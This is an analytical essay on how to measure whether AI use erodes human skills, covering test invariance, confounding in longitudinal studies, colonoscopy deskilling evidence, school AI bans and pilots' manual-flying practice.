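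Hidden AI use already shows up in data from real tests. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how long students took on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, and on graph problems, which are harder to paste, in an online mathematics placement test. After ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems in unsupervised tests fell relative to graph problems by 1.11% a quarter, for a cumulative drop of 11.6%. It did not fall in supervised tests. If students had become quicker or lazier at word problems, it should have fallen there too, so secret AI use is the most natural explanation. These figures are for response times, not scores, but a student who pastes in a problem has not shown the skill the item was meant to measure.

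Evidence from before chatbots makes unsupervised testing look safer than it is now. *Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement* reviews studies in which people did slightly better without supervision, but apparently only on tests whose answers they could look up. Most reasoning tests showed no such advantage. Few of the studies checked for measurement invariance. The review also notes that a chatbot can now solve verbal reasoning tasks for the test-taker. It considers puzzles made of figures safer because they are hard to describe to someone else, but a chatbot that can read a photograph of the puzzle removes much of that protection.

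Supervision doesn't help when people make less effort, as Liu and colleagues' participants seem to have done when they skipped problems after losing the chatbot. If auditors give up mainly on the long items at the end of a test, only those items will appear to have become harder, and a check for invariance can detect this. If they try slightly less hard on every item, their scores will look the same as those of less able auditors.

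### Did IQ gains reflect the same ability?

Researchers have spent decades on this problem with IQ tests. James Flynn documented large gains in scores between generations, which could mean that people had become more intelligent or that they had become familiar with particular kinds of question.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, examined this question in five sets of test results. One compared Dutch scores on the Wechsler test for adults from 1967 and 1999, and another followed a Dutch children's test from 1982 to 1993. They fitted the measurement model to each generation and found that invariance did not hold. The intercepts of some but not all subtests had changed, which means that people from different generations with the same underlying ability got different scores, and the difference was the same at every level of ability.

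So nobody can read the whole gain in scores as a gain in the abilities the tests are meant to measure, though some of it may be real. The result also doesn't show why the intercepts moved. Schooling, familiarity with tests and changes in everyday language could all have moved them.

*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) analysed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive editions of the Wechsler test for children between 1957 and 1999. If the score gains had come purely from general ability, each subtest would have risen in proportion to its loading on general ability. Performance subtests, such as arranging blocks to match a pattern, rose by more than that, and verbal subtests by less. The performance gains looked larger than the verbal ones when the study compared editions of the test, but the verbal gains looked slightly larger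 when it compared earlier-born with later-born children.

The Austrian study *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* bears more directly on variance shares. It reports that average scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different abilities weakened. Someone who tracked only the variance the abilities share would have seen a decline while average scores rose. The samples were not closely matched, since 58% of the people tested in 2018 were in the two highest of five education levels, compared with 34% in 2005. Giangrande and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about general ability from such correlations, because the correlations also depend on loadings and error variances. The unexplained share depends on both as well.

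### What the checks catch and what they miss

The simplest safeguard is to keep some items the same every year and compare years using only those. These anchor items must be equally difficult each year for a person of a given skill. In the study of response times, the graph problems served as anchors because students could not easily hand them to a chatbot.

A second check looks for differential item functioning, in which people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of success on an item. In the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Peh and colleagues describe, researchers sort people by total score. Among people with the same total, they compare the two groups' odds of success on one item, then pool the results over all totals. An odds ratio of 1 means the item works the same way for both groups.

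For auditors with a total of about 12 out of 20, the odds of finding an invented reference rise from 60:40 in 2026 to 74:26 in 2030, a ratio of 1.9. The odds of finding an ordinary error fall from 60:40 to 54:46, a ratio of 0.78. The procedure would therefore flag the six invented references as easier to find and the 14 ordinary errors as harder. It would not show which items had actually changed, because it matches people on totals that include all 20.

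If the analyst uses the 14 ordinary errors as anchors, auditors appear to have lost 0.06 per item, which is the true loss of 0.3 SD. If the analyst uses the six invented references, auditors appear to have gained 0.14 per item, or 0.7 SD. Both accounts fit the averages equally well. Using the larger group of items as anchors gives the right answer here, but it would give the wrong one if news about AI's mistakes had made 14 kinds of error easier to find instead of six. To choose between the accounts, the analyst has to know something about the items, such as that chatbots have made invented references notorious.

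The most thorough check is a multi-group factor model, which Wicherts and colleagues used. Researchers fit the measurement model to all groups at once, require first the loadings and then the intercepts and error variances to be equal across groups, and see how much worse the model fits at each step. They often measure fit with an index called CFI, where 1 is perfect, and accept a step if CFI falls by no more than 0.01.

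*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) applies this check to a questionnaire about students' reliance on AI. CFI changed by no more than 0.002 in comparisons between men and women, between students whose parents did and did not go to university, and between science and other majors. This result is useful because the metric needs stable measures of both AI use and skill. But the study compared groups of students, not years. A student who agreed in 2024 that she relied on AI for drafting may have meant that it suggested sentences, and by 2026 she may mean that it writes the essay.

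### A drift that all items share

None of these checks can detect a change that affects every item in proportion to its loading. Suppose that something other than skill lowers each item's expected score by its loading times k. Then

intercept − loading × k + loading × skill = intercept + loading × (skill − k)

The left side of the equation describes a harder test, and the right side describes less skilled people. Because the two sides are equal, no analysis of the item scores can show whether the test is harder or the people are less skilled.

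*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with results from 19,474 German 15-year-olds who took the same 16-item test of reasoning with geometric figures in 2012, 2018 or 2022. Scores fell by 0.34 to 0.38 SD over the decade, or about 5 IQ points. Requiring strict invariance lowered CFI only from 0.968 to 0.964. This step tested only the error variances, because the starting model already held the loadings and thresholds equal, but that model fitted well. The researchers concluded that the fall reflected a real decline in the pupils' ability rather than an artefact of, for example, the way the test was given.

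The pupils of 2012 worked on paper, however, and those of 2018 and 2022 worked on computers. Of the 0.34 SD decline in estimated ability, 0.25 SD came between 2012 and 2018, when the format changed, and only 0.09 SD came between the two rounds on computers. If working on a screen made all the puzzles somewhat harder, the test would still have passed the check. The decline may be real, but invariance can't establish that. A trial that gave some pupils the paper version and others the computer version in the same year, at random, could have measured the effect of the format. (AI chatbots are not a candidate explanation, because all three rounds took place before ChatGPT came out.)

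A monitoring body would face the same ambiguity if it moved its test online, stopped paying participants or cut the time limit. A general loss of effort is the hardest case to classify, because AI itself might cause it. An auditor who has lost patience with slow work will miss errors on the job too, so her employer may not care whether this counts as lost skill. The remedy may still differ, because better incentives can restore effort but not forgotten knowledge.

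A change in loadings creates a similar ambiguity. If every item becomes half as sensitive to skill, the results look the same as if people's skills had become half as spread out. A body tracking variance might then report that auditors had become more alike when only its test had become less sensitive to their differences.

### Keeping a test when some of its items have drifted

Few tests used for a decade would show exact invariance on every item. Partial invariance is a milder standard that requires it only for some items. Researchers let the intercepts or loadings of the items that have drifted differ between years, hold those of the other items equal, and estimate the change in skill from the stable items. For the auditors, the estimate comes from the 14 ordinary errors and gives the correct loss of 0.3 SD.

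There is a good case for this approach, because discarding the whole test would discard the only record of what auditors could do in 2026. Small differences between items often matter little, and researchers have developed methods that tolerate them. The alignment method, for example, estimates the group averages that leave most items nearly unchanged and allow a few to differ a lot. But it assumes that most items are stable, so it has the weakness described above. If most items have drifted in the same direction, the method will flag the stable minority as the exceptions.

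Partial invariance also rescues averages more easily than variance shares. A share that the body calculates from total scores still includes the items that have drifted, so it has to use either the estimated skill or the stable items alone. Dropping items makes a test less reliable. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for this:

new reliability = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the old reliability and k is the new length divided by the old one. If the 20-item test has a reliability of 0.80, the 14-item version has 0.74. A true explained share of 20% would appear as 16% on the long test and 14.7% on the short one, so the repair would slightly raise the unexplained share. To avoid this, the body would have to recalculate its earlier figures from the same 14 items.

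### When the job changes but the test does not

A test can pass every check for invariance and still become less relevant because the work outside the test has changed. Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, calls this "AI-mediated construct drift". Gui's example is English tests for university applicants, which measure how well people read and write without help. Universities use the scores to judge whether applicants can cope with courses in English. But many students now read, translate and revise with AI, so a score may accurately measure their unaided English and still be a poorer guide to how they will cope with their courses.

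The skills people need at work may be changing. *AI and human cognition* (AI World, 2026) summarises a 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers, which describes a shift from gathering information and solving problems towards verifying and overseeing AI's output. If auditors' work has shifted in this way, a report-writing test would measure something they seldom do. Having them find errors in a report would be closer to their new job, though perhaps not close enough if all the errors are ones that people make.

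This objection to unaided tests is weaker for oversight than for English exams. Gui points out that students still need enough English to tell whether a translation is plausible or an AI summary is accurate. Overseers need their own knowledge for the same reason. But they also need to work well with AI, which Riedl and Weidmann found is partly a separate skill.

Gui suggests an additional kind of test, in which everyone uses the same AI assistant, with fixed limits on what it may do and a record of each exchange. That would make candidates comparable within one year, but results would be harder to compare across years. If the testing body kept the 2026 assistant, by 2030 it would be measuring how well people work with an obsolete tool. If it updated the assistant, the baseline performance on every item would change. There is also no established test to build on. Peh and colleagues cite a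 recent review that found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to control AI agents, and AI World reports that the field still lacks a validated way to track cognitive change over time.

Descriptions of jobs can help in deciding what a test should cover. Cantarella and colleagues use O*NET, a US database based on surveys of what occupations demand. It rates about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge by their importance to each occupation and the level of proficiency required. The researchers multiplied the two ratings, calculated how the result changed from 2011 to 2025, and compared that change with a score from 0 to 1 for how much AI had advanced in each capability.

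Within occupations, the required level of the capabilities most exposed to AI rose slightly, by about half a percentage point for each additional 0.25 in exposure score. But across occupations, the overall range of required capabilities fell by 3.5 percentage points for each additional 0.25 in exposure score, or by 6.5 points on an alternative measure of exposure. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that jobs are becoming more specialised.

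The first result is fragile. When the researchers left out the importance ratings and used only the required level, the estimate fell by more than half on one exposure measure and almost to zero on the other. Most of the period came before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't have caused much of the change. The alternative measure, which counts AI publications related to each capability, ranks physical stamina as the most exposed.

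Even if both results are right, they don't show whether people still have the skills their jobs demand, such as deductive reasoning, which the main exposure measure ranks first. Job descriptions can also leave out skills that people still need. If descriptions of auditing no longer mention tracing figures by hand because AI now does it, a test based on those descriptions would drop the items on tracing. But someone still has to be able to trace figures when the AI gets them wrong. An oversight test should therefore be based on the mistakes overseers need to catch, including mistakes in work they no longer do themselves.

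## Confounding when people are followed over time

Even with a perfect test, a monitoring body wouldn't know why auditors with AI score differently from auditors without it. People or their employers choose whether they use AI, and the reasons may be related to skill. Anything that affects both AI access and skill is a confounder, and it distorts the link between the two.

### Who gets AI in the first place

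Suppose a firm gives AI to half of its auditors and favours the more skilled ones, so that the correlation between skill and having AI is 0.3. The auditors with AI then start 0.6 SD ahead on average. (Access coded as 0 or 1 has an SD of 0.5, and 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.) Over the next two years, using AI lowers each user's skill by 0.6 SD, so both groups end up with the same average. Access now explains none of the variance in skill and the unexplained share is 100%, although half the auditors have lost 0.6 SD.

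Another firm gives AI to the auditors who are struggling, so the correlation between AI access and initial skill is −0.3. If AI has no effect on skill, the auditors with access still score 0.6 SD lower than the others, as they did before, and access explains 0.3² = 9% of the variance. If AI instead lowers their skill by 0.6 SD, the gap grows to 1.2 SD and access explains 28%. The same loss would explain only 8% if the firm had assigned AI at random.

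Such selection can also happen without any plan, because people have their own reasons for taking up AI.

If the firms had tested their auditors before AI arrived, they could compare each auditor's score with her earlier one. In the firm that favoured its best auditors, this comparison would show that the AI users' scores fell by 0.6 SD and the others' scores did not change. This is the main reason to follow the same people over time, but repeated testing has its own problems.

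### Problems with testing the same people again

A person's skill may fall before they start using AI. For example, an auditor who sleeps badly after the birth of her child might begin to miss errors in March and turn to AI in April to keep up with her work. If the body tests people once a year, its records will show that she started using AI and that her score fell, but not which happened first. Monthly tests would show the order, though few employers would agree to them.

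Luck can produce the opposite mistake. On a test with a reliability of 0.6, auditors who score 1 SD below average will score only about 0.6 SD below it the next time, because part of their first result was bad luck. This is regression to the mean. If a firm gives these auditors AI because of their poor results, and the AI makes their scores 0.4 SD lower than they would otherwise have been, they will score the same as before and the AI will look harmless.

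People leaving can also hide a loss of skill. Suppose that five auditors find 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 errors, an average of 12. A year later each would find one error fewer, but the weakest has left the firm. The other four find 9, 11, 13 and 15, again an average of 12. The body can detect the loss by comparing only people who took both tests, since those four averaged 13 the year before. But if people leave because their skill has fallen, those who stay will have lost less, and this comparison will understate the loss. Drop-out also changes the spread of scores. The variance in this example falls from 8 to 5, so the same gap between people with and without AI would account for a larger share of it.

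People often do better on a test the second time because they remember some of the questions or know how to pace themselves. If repetition helps an auditor find one more error and AI use has made her miss one more, her score doesn't change. If people with and without AI gain equally from repetition, neither the explained share nor the gap between the two groups changes. But an auditor with a chatbot at work can ask it about the test afterwards and learn what she missed, so she may gain more. The body could estimate retest gains by adding new people every year. If returning auditors find 12 errors and comparable newcomers find 11, repetition may account for the difference, although the returning auditors are also the ones who chose to stay.

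The hardest confounders to handle are those that earlier AI use has changed. Suppose AI lets an auditor finish her reports faster, so her manager gives her more clients. She then relies on AI even more the next year and has less time to check anything carefully. Her caseload now affects both her AI use and her skill. Analysts usually handle a confounder like this by comparing people with equal caseloads. But if AI causes her to make one extra error through lost practice and another through the heavier caseload, that comparison will show only the first. If analysts ignore caseload, the harm from heavy workloads that have nothing to do with AI may look like harm from AI.

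### Age, year and generation

Suppose an organization tests auditors aged 30, 40 and 50 in 2026, and each age group finds 12 errors on average. In 2036 it tests auditors of the same ages, and each group finds 11 on average. At least three explanations fit these results exactly.

| Explanation | Effect of being ten years older | Effect of being born ten years later | Change for everyone from 2026 to 2036 |
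|---|---|---|---|
| Only the times have changed | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Skill fades with age, and each generation starts out weaker | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Skill grows with age, and each generation starts out stronger | +1 | +1 | −2 |

An auditor who was 30 in 2026 is 40 in 2036, and her score has fallen from 12 errors caught to 11. If the spread of AI is the only thing that changed for everyone in that decade, it may have lowered auditors' scores by zero, one or two errors. More data of the same kind won't show which, because age always equals the current year minus the year of birth. An analyst who assumes a different trend for one of the three can always adjust the other two to fit the data equally well.

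The body therefore has to add an assumption, such as that auditors neither gain nor lose skill between 40 and 50. Only steady trends cause this difficulty. If scores at every age had dropped suddenly in 2023, neither ageing nor a gradual change between generations could explain the drop. But AI use has spread over several years, so its effect could look like a steady trend. Comparing people of the same age with and without AI in the same year avoids this difficulty, but brings back the problem of selection and becomes impossible once everybody has AI.

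Test scores have started to fall in some groups for reasons unrelated to AI, and this trend could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The German pupils' reasoning scores, for example, were falling before ChatGPT was released. *The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis* (2026), which compares AI's possible effect on thinking with the effect of machines on physical fitness, lists this reversal of the IQ gains among its confounders.

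German scores fell by 0.34 SD in ten years. If a body had started testing a similar population in 2022 and found a fall of 0.14 SD by 2026, a decline at the German rate would account for all of it. But between the two rounds taken on computers, German scores fell more slowly, by 0.09 SD in four years. Subtracting that decline instead would leave 0.05 SD for AI or anything else that is new. The estimate of AI's effect therefore depends heavily on which earlier trend the analyst extends, and a programme that starts after most people have begun using AI will have no earlier trend of its own.

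### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill after using AI comes from a study with many of these problems. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large intestine with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

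*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, as part of a trial that switched the system on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI, 795 from the roughly three months before the introduction and 648 from the roughly three months after it, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre.

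The detection rate fell by six percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If nothing else had changed, the doctors were now missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

A variance share makes this look trivial. Suppose we score each of the 1,443 procedures as 1 if the doctor found an adenoma and 0 if not. The overall rate is 25.7%, so the variance is 0.257 × 0.743, or 0.191. The difference between the two periods contributes

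0.551 × 0.449 × 0.0605² = 0.0009

where the first two numbers are the fractions of procedures before and after the introduction. That is about 0.5% of the variance, which leaves an unexplained share of 99.5%. Whether the patient was at least 60 explains about 5.6%, because older people have more adenomas.

The share also depends on what the analyst counts as one observation. If each doctor had done 38 procedures in each period and the analyst used the doctors' detection rates instead of single procedures, much of the chance variation between patients would average out. The same fall could then explain up to 15% of the variance.

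#### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got AI, so any other change that winter could have caused the fall. One large change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI.

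In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have left the doctors tired or short of time. But the numbers don't show that the doctors were busier overall, because at least some of the additional procedures took up time previously spent on screening. The patients may also have been different, which I think matters more.

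The study recorded some differences between the earlier and later patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection. More of them were men and more had sedation, both of which Budzyń and colleagues expected to raise detection. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result.

But the records give no reason for the procedure in 37% of cases, and detection rates differ widely by reason. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients who came for a check after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. If the proportion of such check-ups in Poland had fallen by 10 percentage points, a similar difference would have lowered the detection rate by 2.7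 points without any loss of skill. Among the Polish patients whose reason is known, check-ups became more common, so this explanation works only if they became less common among the rest.

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, less than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a summary of 20 randomized trials in which such AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. Either the AI in Poland helped much less than usual, or something had lowered detection both with and without it. That could have been lost skill or a change in the patients.

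*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports the objection that two other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy is weak support for this objection, because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, with a margin of error that just includes zero. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did stay at about 0.06, so any additional growths the doctors missed were probably not the most dangerous ones. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the intestine, so they couldn't tell whether the doctors had become worse at detecting growths or were inspecting more hastily.

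The rate fell by 12 percentage points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%, and by less than 1 point at the centre where it started lowest, at 21.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls could be regression to the mean. Regression to the mean would explain the fall across all four centres only if their overall rate had been unusually high by chance in the autumn of 2021.

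#### Would it be a loss of skill?

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months and suggests that their habits changed instead. The doctors also kept practising, since they did almost half of the procedures in the later period without AI. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it.

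In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that the doctors may have put less effort into watching every image and more into exposing the whole surface of the intestine, because an AI was marking growths for them. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Nobody tested whether practice would bring the detection rate back, so the study can't show internalized deskilling. In their reply, three of the study's researchers describe the work as hypothesis-generating and say that future trials need control conditions and careful attention to changes over time.

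### Later studies found no fall

Yuichi Mori, one of those three, also worked on the Norwegian trial, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of procedures before they had AI and in 30.0% after they stopped using it.

For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so the trial makes a six-point fall unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

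The figures for the seven less experienced doctors show how drop-out can mislead. Their combined rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly because of a change in who did the procedures, though the rise could be mistaken for learning from the AI. The two doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase, while two with higher rates did 112 and 132. If every doctor had kept their earlier rate, the combined rate would still have risen to 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for who did each procedure and found almost no change.

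Their trial has the same weakness as the Polish study, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order and there was no group without AI. On average, the less experienced doctors did their last procedures about 17 months after their first. They would normally have improved in that time, which could have hidden a loss.

A Japanese centre used AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found that in procedures without AI, doctors with high initial detection rates kept improving and the others stayed about the same. This design is better than a comparison of two periods for judging how much AI helps, because rooms with and without AI were in use at the same time. But it is no better at detecting lost skill, because it had no separate group of doctors who never used AI.

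*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, warns of a different danger, that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors in the study found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the procedures without AI, and the letter argues that this pattern is too consistent to be chance. Even if it isn't chance, it may still be due to differences between the patients, because the centre didn't assign them to rooms at random and the researchers matched the groups only on the characteristics they had recorded.

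The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent, which seems right. But in June 2026, two weeks after the Norwegian trial appeared, a Scientific American article presented only the Polish study, as a demonstration of how quickly AI can erode human abilities.

### Three surveys of AI users

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university campus over six months. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first survey to 22 of 23 in the third. Over the same period, the proportion who were confident they could solve difficult problems on their own fell from 90% to 73%, and the proportion confident they could check the answers fell from 86% to 68%. The researchers sometimes call this deskilling or skill erosion.

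The three surveys did not follow a fixed group of people. They had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some people dropped out and others joined, and the results compare the totals for each survey, not individuals. Women made up 33% of the second group and 61% of the third. The fall in confidence about solving difficult problems is a change from 2 doubters among 20 people to 6 among 22, and some of those 6 may have been newcomers.

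Confidence can also fall without any loss of skill. Someone who has seen a chatbot make a convincing mistake may trust herself less to check its work without having become any worse at it, and her lower confidence may even be more accurate. Confidence also rose on at least one measure. On the hardest of four test problems, the proportion who said they could prove their answer correct rose from 67% to 80%, though only 48% of the answers in the third survey were right.

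The four problems, which were the same in each survey, do measure performance. People got 75% of their answers right in the first survey, 76% in the second and 72% in the third. With only about 80 answers per survey, these differences could easily be due to chance. The score rose slightly in the second survey because 31 people answered the easiest problem and only 15 answered the hardest. If each problem counts equally, the figures are 75%, 72% and 73%.

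In the third survey, 64% of people asked ChatGPT about the hardest problem, so this was not an unaided test either. Those who took part more than once had also seen the problems before. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and call their results exploratory. By the third survey every participant used ChatGPT, so none could serve as a control.

### Ways to deal with confounding

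Randomized trials avoid selection, and during an outage of an AI system, researchers can observe people who did not choose to work without it. A monitoring body will often have neither and must find other comparisons.

#### Staggered introductions

If two of the four Polish centres had got AI in December 2021 and the other two a year later, the suspension of screening would have affected both groups. If detection had fallen by 6 points at the centres with AI and by 4 points at those still waiting, the best estimate of AI's effect would be a fall of 2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that detection would have changed equally in both groups without AI. That assumption is more likely to hold if a lottery decides which centres get AI first.

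The comparison can go wrong once the early group has had AI for a while. Suppose that each year of AI use adds one error to a person's yearly total. When the late group starts in the third year, its total rises by one error per person, but so does the early group's. An analyst who uses the early group as the comparison will therefore find no effect. The analyst can avoid this by comparing new users only with people who do not have AI yet, but eventually there will be none left.

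A study of AI in US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals comes close to this design. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports detection rates by period and by whether the tool was available. But the researchers didn't know which procedures the doctors had used it in, so they couldn't measure how well the doctors did without it.

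Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. These trials work best when the effect of the first period wears off before the second. Internalized deskilling is a lasting effect, so doctors who had AI first would still be impaired in their period without it. Researchers would therefore need to compare them with doctors who had not had AI yet.

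#### Siblings and weights

Comparing siblings, like comparing twins, removes some differences between families but doesn't explain why only one sibling uses AI. The other may also pick up habits from the one who does, or borrow that sibling's account.

Sibling comparisons also magnify the effect of errors in the record of AI use. Suppose the record has a reliability of 0.7 and siblings' recorded use correlates at 0.5. In a comparison of unrelated people, random errors would shrink the estimated effect to 70% of its true size. Between siblings, they would shrink it to (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 40%, because siblings differ less in their real use but the errors are just as large. A finding of "no difference between siblings" may therefore be due only to poor records.

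Epidemiologists use inverse-probability weighting to adjust for confounders that earlier exposure has changed, such as the auditor's caseload. The analyst estimates how likely each person was to use AI, given her caseload and earlier AI use, and gives more weight to people whose choice was unusual. If 80 of 100 auditors with heavy caseloads use AI, each of them gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and each of the other 20 gets 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so both groups count as 100 people. Once the analyst has done the same for auditors with light caseloads, AI use is no longer correlated with caseload. The analyst can then compare auditors with different histories of AI use without holding caseload fixed, so the comparison still includes the harm AI does by increasing caseload.

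The method requires records of every important confounder, including ones that are hard to record, such as tiredness or curiosity. It also becomes unreliable as AI spreads. If 99 of the 100 auditors with heavy caseloads use AI, the one who doesn't has to represent all 100.

#### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

Sometimes an outside authority changes people's access to AI regardless of their skill, which researchers call a natural experiment. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI. According to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026), New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students.

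New York offers the better comparison, because eighth-graders are usually in middle school and ninth-graders in high school. Suppose that over the next year the unaided scores of New York's eighth-graders improve by 0.02 SD more than those of its ninth-graders, while in similar cities without a ban eighth-graders improve by 0.01 SD less than ninth-graders. The estimated effect of the ban is 0.03 SD. Los Angeles has no exempt grades, so researchers would have to compare its pupils with those of other districts. A new curriculum or a change in the population could also produce a 0.03 SD difference between districts.

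A ban at school also doesn't stop pupils from using AI at home. If New York's ban cut the proportion of pupils who used AI for schoolwork from 70% to 40%, and affected scores in no other way, the 0.03 SD gap would come entirely from the 30% of pupils who stopped, an average of 0.1 SD each. This would barely change the unexplained share, because a gap of 0.03 SD between groups of equal size explains about 0.02% of the variance.

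The districts may have acted for reasons such as falling results, and unusually bad results tend to recover the next year with or without a ban. Researchers can check for this by looking at several years of scores from before September 2026. They can also use New York's age limit to see whether any benefit lasts, because most of this year's eighth-graders will move to schools outside the ban in autumn 2027. Since these pupils are still learning, the findings will mostly concern never-skilling.

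## When a variance share is informative

A variance share is most informative in a randomized experiment. Suppose a firm randomly gives half of its auditors access to AI, then tests all of them without AI after one year and again after two. AI access explains 5.9% of the variance in scores after one year and 20% after two, so the unexplained share falls from 94.1% to 80%. If auditors with the same access differ from one another as much as before, the effect of AI has doubled from 0.5 to 1 standard deviation, and the firm would be right to worry.

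To get from the share back to the effect, we solve the earlier formula for the gap in SDs:

d = √( R² ÷ (p(1−p) × (1 − R²)) )

When p is ½, the first share gives 0.059 ÷ (0.25 × 0.941) = 0.25, whose square root is 0.5. The second gives 0.2 ÷ (0.25 × 0.8) = 1, whose square root is 1. On a test with a reliability of 0.8, the firm would see shares of 4.7% and 16% and would have to divide them by 0.8 before using the formula.

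### What has to stay the same

This calculation relies on five conditions. If any one fails, the share can rise from 5.9% to 20% even though AI does no more harm to each user than before.

| Condition | How the share could rise without it |
|---|---|
| Access is random | AI lowers skill by 0.5 SD in both years, but in the second year managers give it to auditors who were already almost 0.5 SD weaker. |
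| The same proportion of people have access | AI lowers skill by 1 SD in both years, but access spreads from one auditor in 15 to half of them. |
| The unaided test stays the same | AI users have lost 0.5 SD of skill at noticing omissions and 1 SD at tracing figures, and the firm replaces a test of omissions with a test of tracing. |
| Other differences stay the same | AI users find 2 errors fewer than the others in both years, but standard training halves the SD among auditors with the same access from 4 errors to 2. |
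| People without AI keep their skill | In the first year, AI users have lost 1 SD and the others 0.5 SD. By the second year, the others have recovered. |

In the last example, the share more than triples in a year when average skill improves.

A firm can take steps to meet each condition. A lottery makes access random and, if nobody gets AI later, keeps the proportion fixed. Comparing the scores of auditors without AI in the two years shows whether other differences have grown or shrunk. Spillover is harder to prevent because colleagues learn from one another. The firm could hold the lottery among whole offices instead of individuals, so that users and non-users rarely work together, but it would need many offices for a precise estimate. A national monitoring body has much less control because it can't stop AI from spreading or choose who uses it.

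### Why not report the gap itself?

A firm that meets all five conditions hardly needs the share, because the regression gives the gap directly. If the SD is 4 errors, the firm can report that auditors with AI found 2 fewer errors than their colleagues in the first year and 4 fewer in the second. Managers understand error counts, and the comparison also shows the direction of the effect, which a share does not. A reader given only the share would have to work back to these figures.

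A variance share is more useful when there is no single gap to report. Suppose a firm has four offices of equal size, whose auditors find 13, 13, 13 and 9 errors on average, with an SD of 3 within each office. The variance is 3 between the office averages and 9 within each office, so the office explains 3/12, or 25%, of the total variance. If AI access explains only 2%, the firm should probably start by visiting the weak office instead of comparing AI users with non-users. AI might still be the cause, for example if that office lets AI write whole reports while the others use it only to check totals.

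### Practice and experience among pilots

A monitoring body could also compare AI access with other sources of difference, such as years on the job. The comparison is fairest when every factor varies widely among the people tested. Airline pilots, for example, differ greatly in how often they practise flying by hand, but they all have an autopilot, so access to one can't explain why some fly better by hand than others.

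In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. They compared captains and first officers on short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school, total flying hours or hours on the same type of aircraft.

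An earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged 15,020 flying hours and the first officers 3,374, but over the previous 30 days the captains averaged only 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6. Total experience and recent practice therefore each differed between the groups by a factor of between four and five. If pilots in the larger study differed as much, a lack of variation does not explain its weak result for total experience.

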